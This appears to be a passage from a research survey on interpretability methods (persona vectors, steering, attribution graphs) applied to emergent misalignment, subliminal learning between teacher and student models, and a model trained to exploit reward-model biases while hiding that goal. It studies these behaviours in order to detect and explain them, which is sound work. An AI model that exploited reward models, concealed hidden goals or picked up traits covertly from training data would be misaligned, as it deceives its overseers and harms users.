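In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in the stream that correspond to character traits. Their method needs only a short description of the trait as input. According to *Steering at the Source* (2026), it uses 20 questions likely to bring out the trait and five pairs of system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation). One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. The model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows Chen and colleagues in keeping only answers that a second model scores at least 50 out of 100 both for coherence and for showing the intended trait.

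If $h_\ell(x)$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, averaged over the tokens of answer $x$, the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' means:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D^+}\big[h_\ell(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D^-}\big[h_\ell(x)\big]$$

Researchers test the vector by steering. They add $\alpha v_\ell$ to the stream on every forward pass, and a judge model scores the answers. A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this test to 53 traits, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 2.5.

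Monitoring leaves the model unchanged and measures the projection of its activations onto $v_\ell$. This projection should be larger when the model shows more of the trait. A monitor can work even if the direction has no effect on behaviour, because the projection may track something correlated with the trait. Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour, but possibly at strengths the model never reaches by itself.

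Extracting a persona vector doesn't show that a trait is compact. Subtracting two mean activations always gives one vector per layer, even if the model uses many directions for the trait in different contexts. Better evidence comes from removing the direction and measuring how much of the trait remains.

Nadaf (2026) used a related method in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, running Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer's tokens are identical, its wording can't explain the difference in activations. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference, out of 5,120 dimensions. The four resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

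Adding the reckless component to the unmodified model at increasing strengths raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.

### What misaligned models share

Nadaf wanted to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a larger set. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

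Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in models fine-tuned on different data. Most cosine similarities between the directions were above 0.8, and interventions based on one model's direction could suppress misalignment in another. Nadaf found similar agreement among three models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Their shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

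The agreement doesn't extend to all training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, on several datasets. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the wrong direction from the medical model made it worse:

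| Direction removed from the medical model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Its own | 1.3% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.3% |

The format of the data seems to explain part of the difference. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as code, the resulting direction in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original direction. Nadaf's three models all learned from advice, so their agreement fits this result.

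One direction also doesn't account for all the misalignment within a single model. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from an already misaligned model, 36% of the misalignment disappeared (95% interval: 17% to 52%). The rest may arise through other routes, or the intervention may have been too weak.

Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the intervention may have stopped it from learning to give bad advice of any kind.

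### Tracing a direction back to attention heads

An attribution graph starts from a single output token, so it is poorly suited to a trait whose effect is spread over many tokens. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) compared a model's log-probabilities for fixed misaligned and aligned answers to ten validation questions. Fine-tuning on harmful advice raised the log-probability of the misaligned answer by about 0.29 nats per token relative to the aligned one. That changes the odds at an average token by a factor of only 1.3, but over two answers of 100 tokens each it adds up to 29 nats, a factor of about four trillion. A graph for a typical token would therefore show only a small change, although the change may be large at a few tokens.

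Haseeb and Tahir therefore traced a direction instead of a token, an approach they credit to Qin and colleagues. They used three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the same three kinds of advice as Nadaf's models. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the residual stream at layer 23 moved towards the misalignment direction. They tested 368 heads in each model, and three of those heads ranked in the top five by this measure in all three models.

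They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs while it wrote its answers:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

So a few heads carry a large part of a trait that affects whole answers, at least in two of the three models. The evidence comes from nine questions and one training run per dataset. The heads don't form a complete circuit, since copying all five into the original model reproduced only about a fifth of the medical model's shift along its direction and about half in the other two.

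No one seems to have published an attribution graph for an emergently misaligned model or a persona vector, so it is unknown whether such a graph would miss these traits. Researchers could build one for a direction $v$ by replacing the logit at the end of the graph with the projection $v^\top x$. With attention and normalisation frozen, this projection is, like a logit, a linear function of earlier features and error nodes.

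### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing more than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples without the system prompt. In some cases, the student names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

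The filter rules out any explicit mention of cats. Another control uses a teacher and a student that started from different models, and the trait then mostly fails to transfer. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a message about cats that any model could read, since such a message would not depend on a shared starting point.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the shared starting point. The argument is short for a student that minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let both start with weights $\theta_0$, and let a small amount of training change the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$. The student's first gradient step is then proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$, and

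$$\Delta^\top \big(J^\top J \Delta\big) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs the researchers choose. If the teacher's change was a gradient step towards liking cats, a small enough step by the student won't undo that preference and will usually strengthen it. With different starting weights, the two models have different matrices $J$, and the guarantee no longer holds.

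The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect, and $\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2$ could be tiny. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas a teacher with only a system prompt has the same weights as the student.

### A steering vector learned from numbers

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift that the teacher's system prompt causes in the residual stream and the average shift that fine-tuning causes in the student. The student's shift grew more similar to the teacher's during training. In students trained on numbers generated under a neutral prompt, the similarity stayed near 0.1.

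When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher generated numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the vector without the system prompt, the numbers did transmit the trait. In a trained student, resetting the component along the student's own vector to its original value removed more than half of the trait. Adding a constant vector to the stream has the same effect as changing a bias, which is one of a network's weights. A prompt that acts like a steering vector therefore resembles the small weight change in the theorem.

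The theorem leaves much of the experimental pattern unexplained. It describes plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could transfer traits only with optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight. Other researchers report success with plain gradient descent after tuning its settings, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this. They also couldn't transfer traits when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small addition to the weights that can change them in only a few directions.

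Nief and colleagues found that the learned change can be confined to a few positions. The default system prompt of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct includes the word "Qwen". Switching the adapter on only at that word recovered most of the preference for cats or eagles, while switching it on everywhere else had little effect. The early MLP blocks at "Qwen" were enough to recover the preference, and at ranks below 64, a single direction in the adapter's weight changes was also enough.

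Attention then has to carry the signal onwards, because inserting it at the last token before the answer didn't work. A student that learned to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of answers with the usual system prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect also depended on the system prompt in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), where using the same longer prompt in training and testing strengthened it, even in Llama 3 models, which otherwise showed little effect.

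Subliminal learning acts through training, so it bears only indirectly on tracing a forward pass. A graph of the student's answer can't include the teacher or the numbers, but neither acts within the pass. The graph would have to show the vector that the student learned. There seems to be no published attribution graph that tests this, as with emergent misalignment. Nief and colleagues' results suggest that the vector would be fairly easy to trace, since it starts at a few positions in the early layers.

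### Token entanglement

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, offer an explanation based on the output vocabulary. Let $u$ be a token's output vector, its row in the unembedding. If the final stream moves by $\eta\, u_{\text{owl}}$, the logit of "087" changes by

$$\eta\, u_{087}^\top u_{\text{owl}}$$

When a model has more tokens than dimensions, the tokens' unembedding vectors cannot all be orthogonal, so output tokens interfere with each other. Zur and colleagues propose that a teacher model that favors owls produces "087" slightly more often, and that a student model that learns to make "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely.

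Telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct "You love the number 23" raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. For most animals, the numbers linked to the animal were also unusually common in training data from the teacher model that preferred it. Barring the teacher from using tokens with a probability below 5% reduced the success rate of transferring a preference for owls to GPT-4.1 nano from 60% to about 28%. Improbable tokens therefore contribute to the transfer but don't fully explain it.

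Later tests also suggest that token entanglement plays a limited role. Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi and others still found subliminal learning when they trained students only on tokens that weren't entangled. Schrodi and others traced the signal to positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that entanglement is a cause, but not the dominant one, when the training data consists of numbers. Blank and colleagues add that entanglement doesn't explain why a student that prefers cats never names them as its least favourite animal.

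Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by a link between an animal and a number. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) separates four claims: the animal and the number vary together in the output, their output vectors are similar, the animal is readable from a hidden state, and that state controls the answer. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. A number can also be one token in one model and several in another. In two Qwen models, an apparent reversal of the effect disappeared when the comparison included only numbers with the same token count.

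An informal LessWrong post, *was it owl a dream*, tested the idea on a small Llama model. Telling the model to like an animal raised that animal's logit increasingly through the layers, while the effect on the supposedly linked numbers stayed almost flat. The author considers the result inconclusive.

### A hidden goal that the graphs did find

Researchers have applied attribution graphs to at least one trained-in disposition. Marks and others had trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on fictional documents about these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to act on some of the biases. The model also began to act on biases it had not been trained to act on, and the researchers trained it further not to reveal its goal of exploiting them.

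Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model. One feature represented the biases described in the documents. It was active in all 100 short dialogues, but for only one of the same 100 questions presented without the dialogue format. Five similar features were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues. The disposition was therefore present in almost every conversation and had a compact representation.

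The features also appeared in attribution graphs of the biased behaviour. One bias was a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. In the graph for the first word of such a verse, the bias features received input mainly from features for the dialogue format, then combined with poetry features to promote an addition to the finished poem. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, 42% of the model's continuations advised calling 911 and 56% encouraged voting. Suppressing the bias features lowered these figures to 6% and 0%.

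The graph for chocolate in soup was less informative. It showed a weak path from the bias features and stronger paths from ordinary recipe features. Yet steering negatively on the bias features changed the answer from "Chocolate" to "vegetables". A researcher who judged by the edges alone would have underestimated the hidden goal's effect on this answer.

The disposition was easier to find because Lindsey and colleagues knew what the goal was and could start each graph where an odd addition or answer began. The transcoder's training data may also have helped. The sparsity penalty discourages features that are almost always active, but the main bias feature was rare in this data, which included the fictional documents but no dialogues.

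Activation patching between two dialogues could easily have missed the main bias feature, because the feature is active in both. An attribution graph doesn't need a contrasting prompt, so it is better suited to dispositions that are always present, provided the dictionary has a feature for them.
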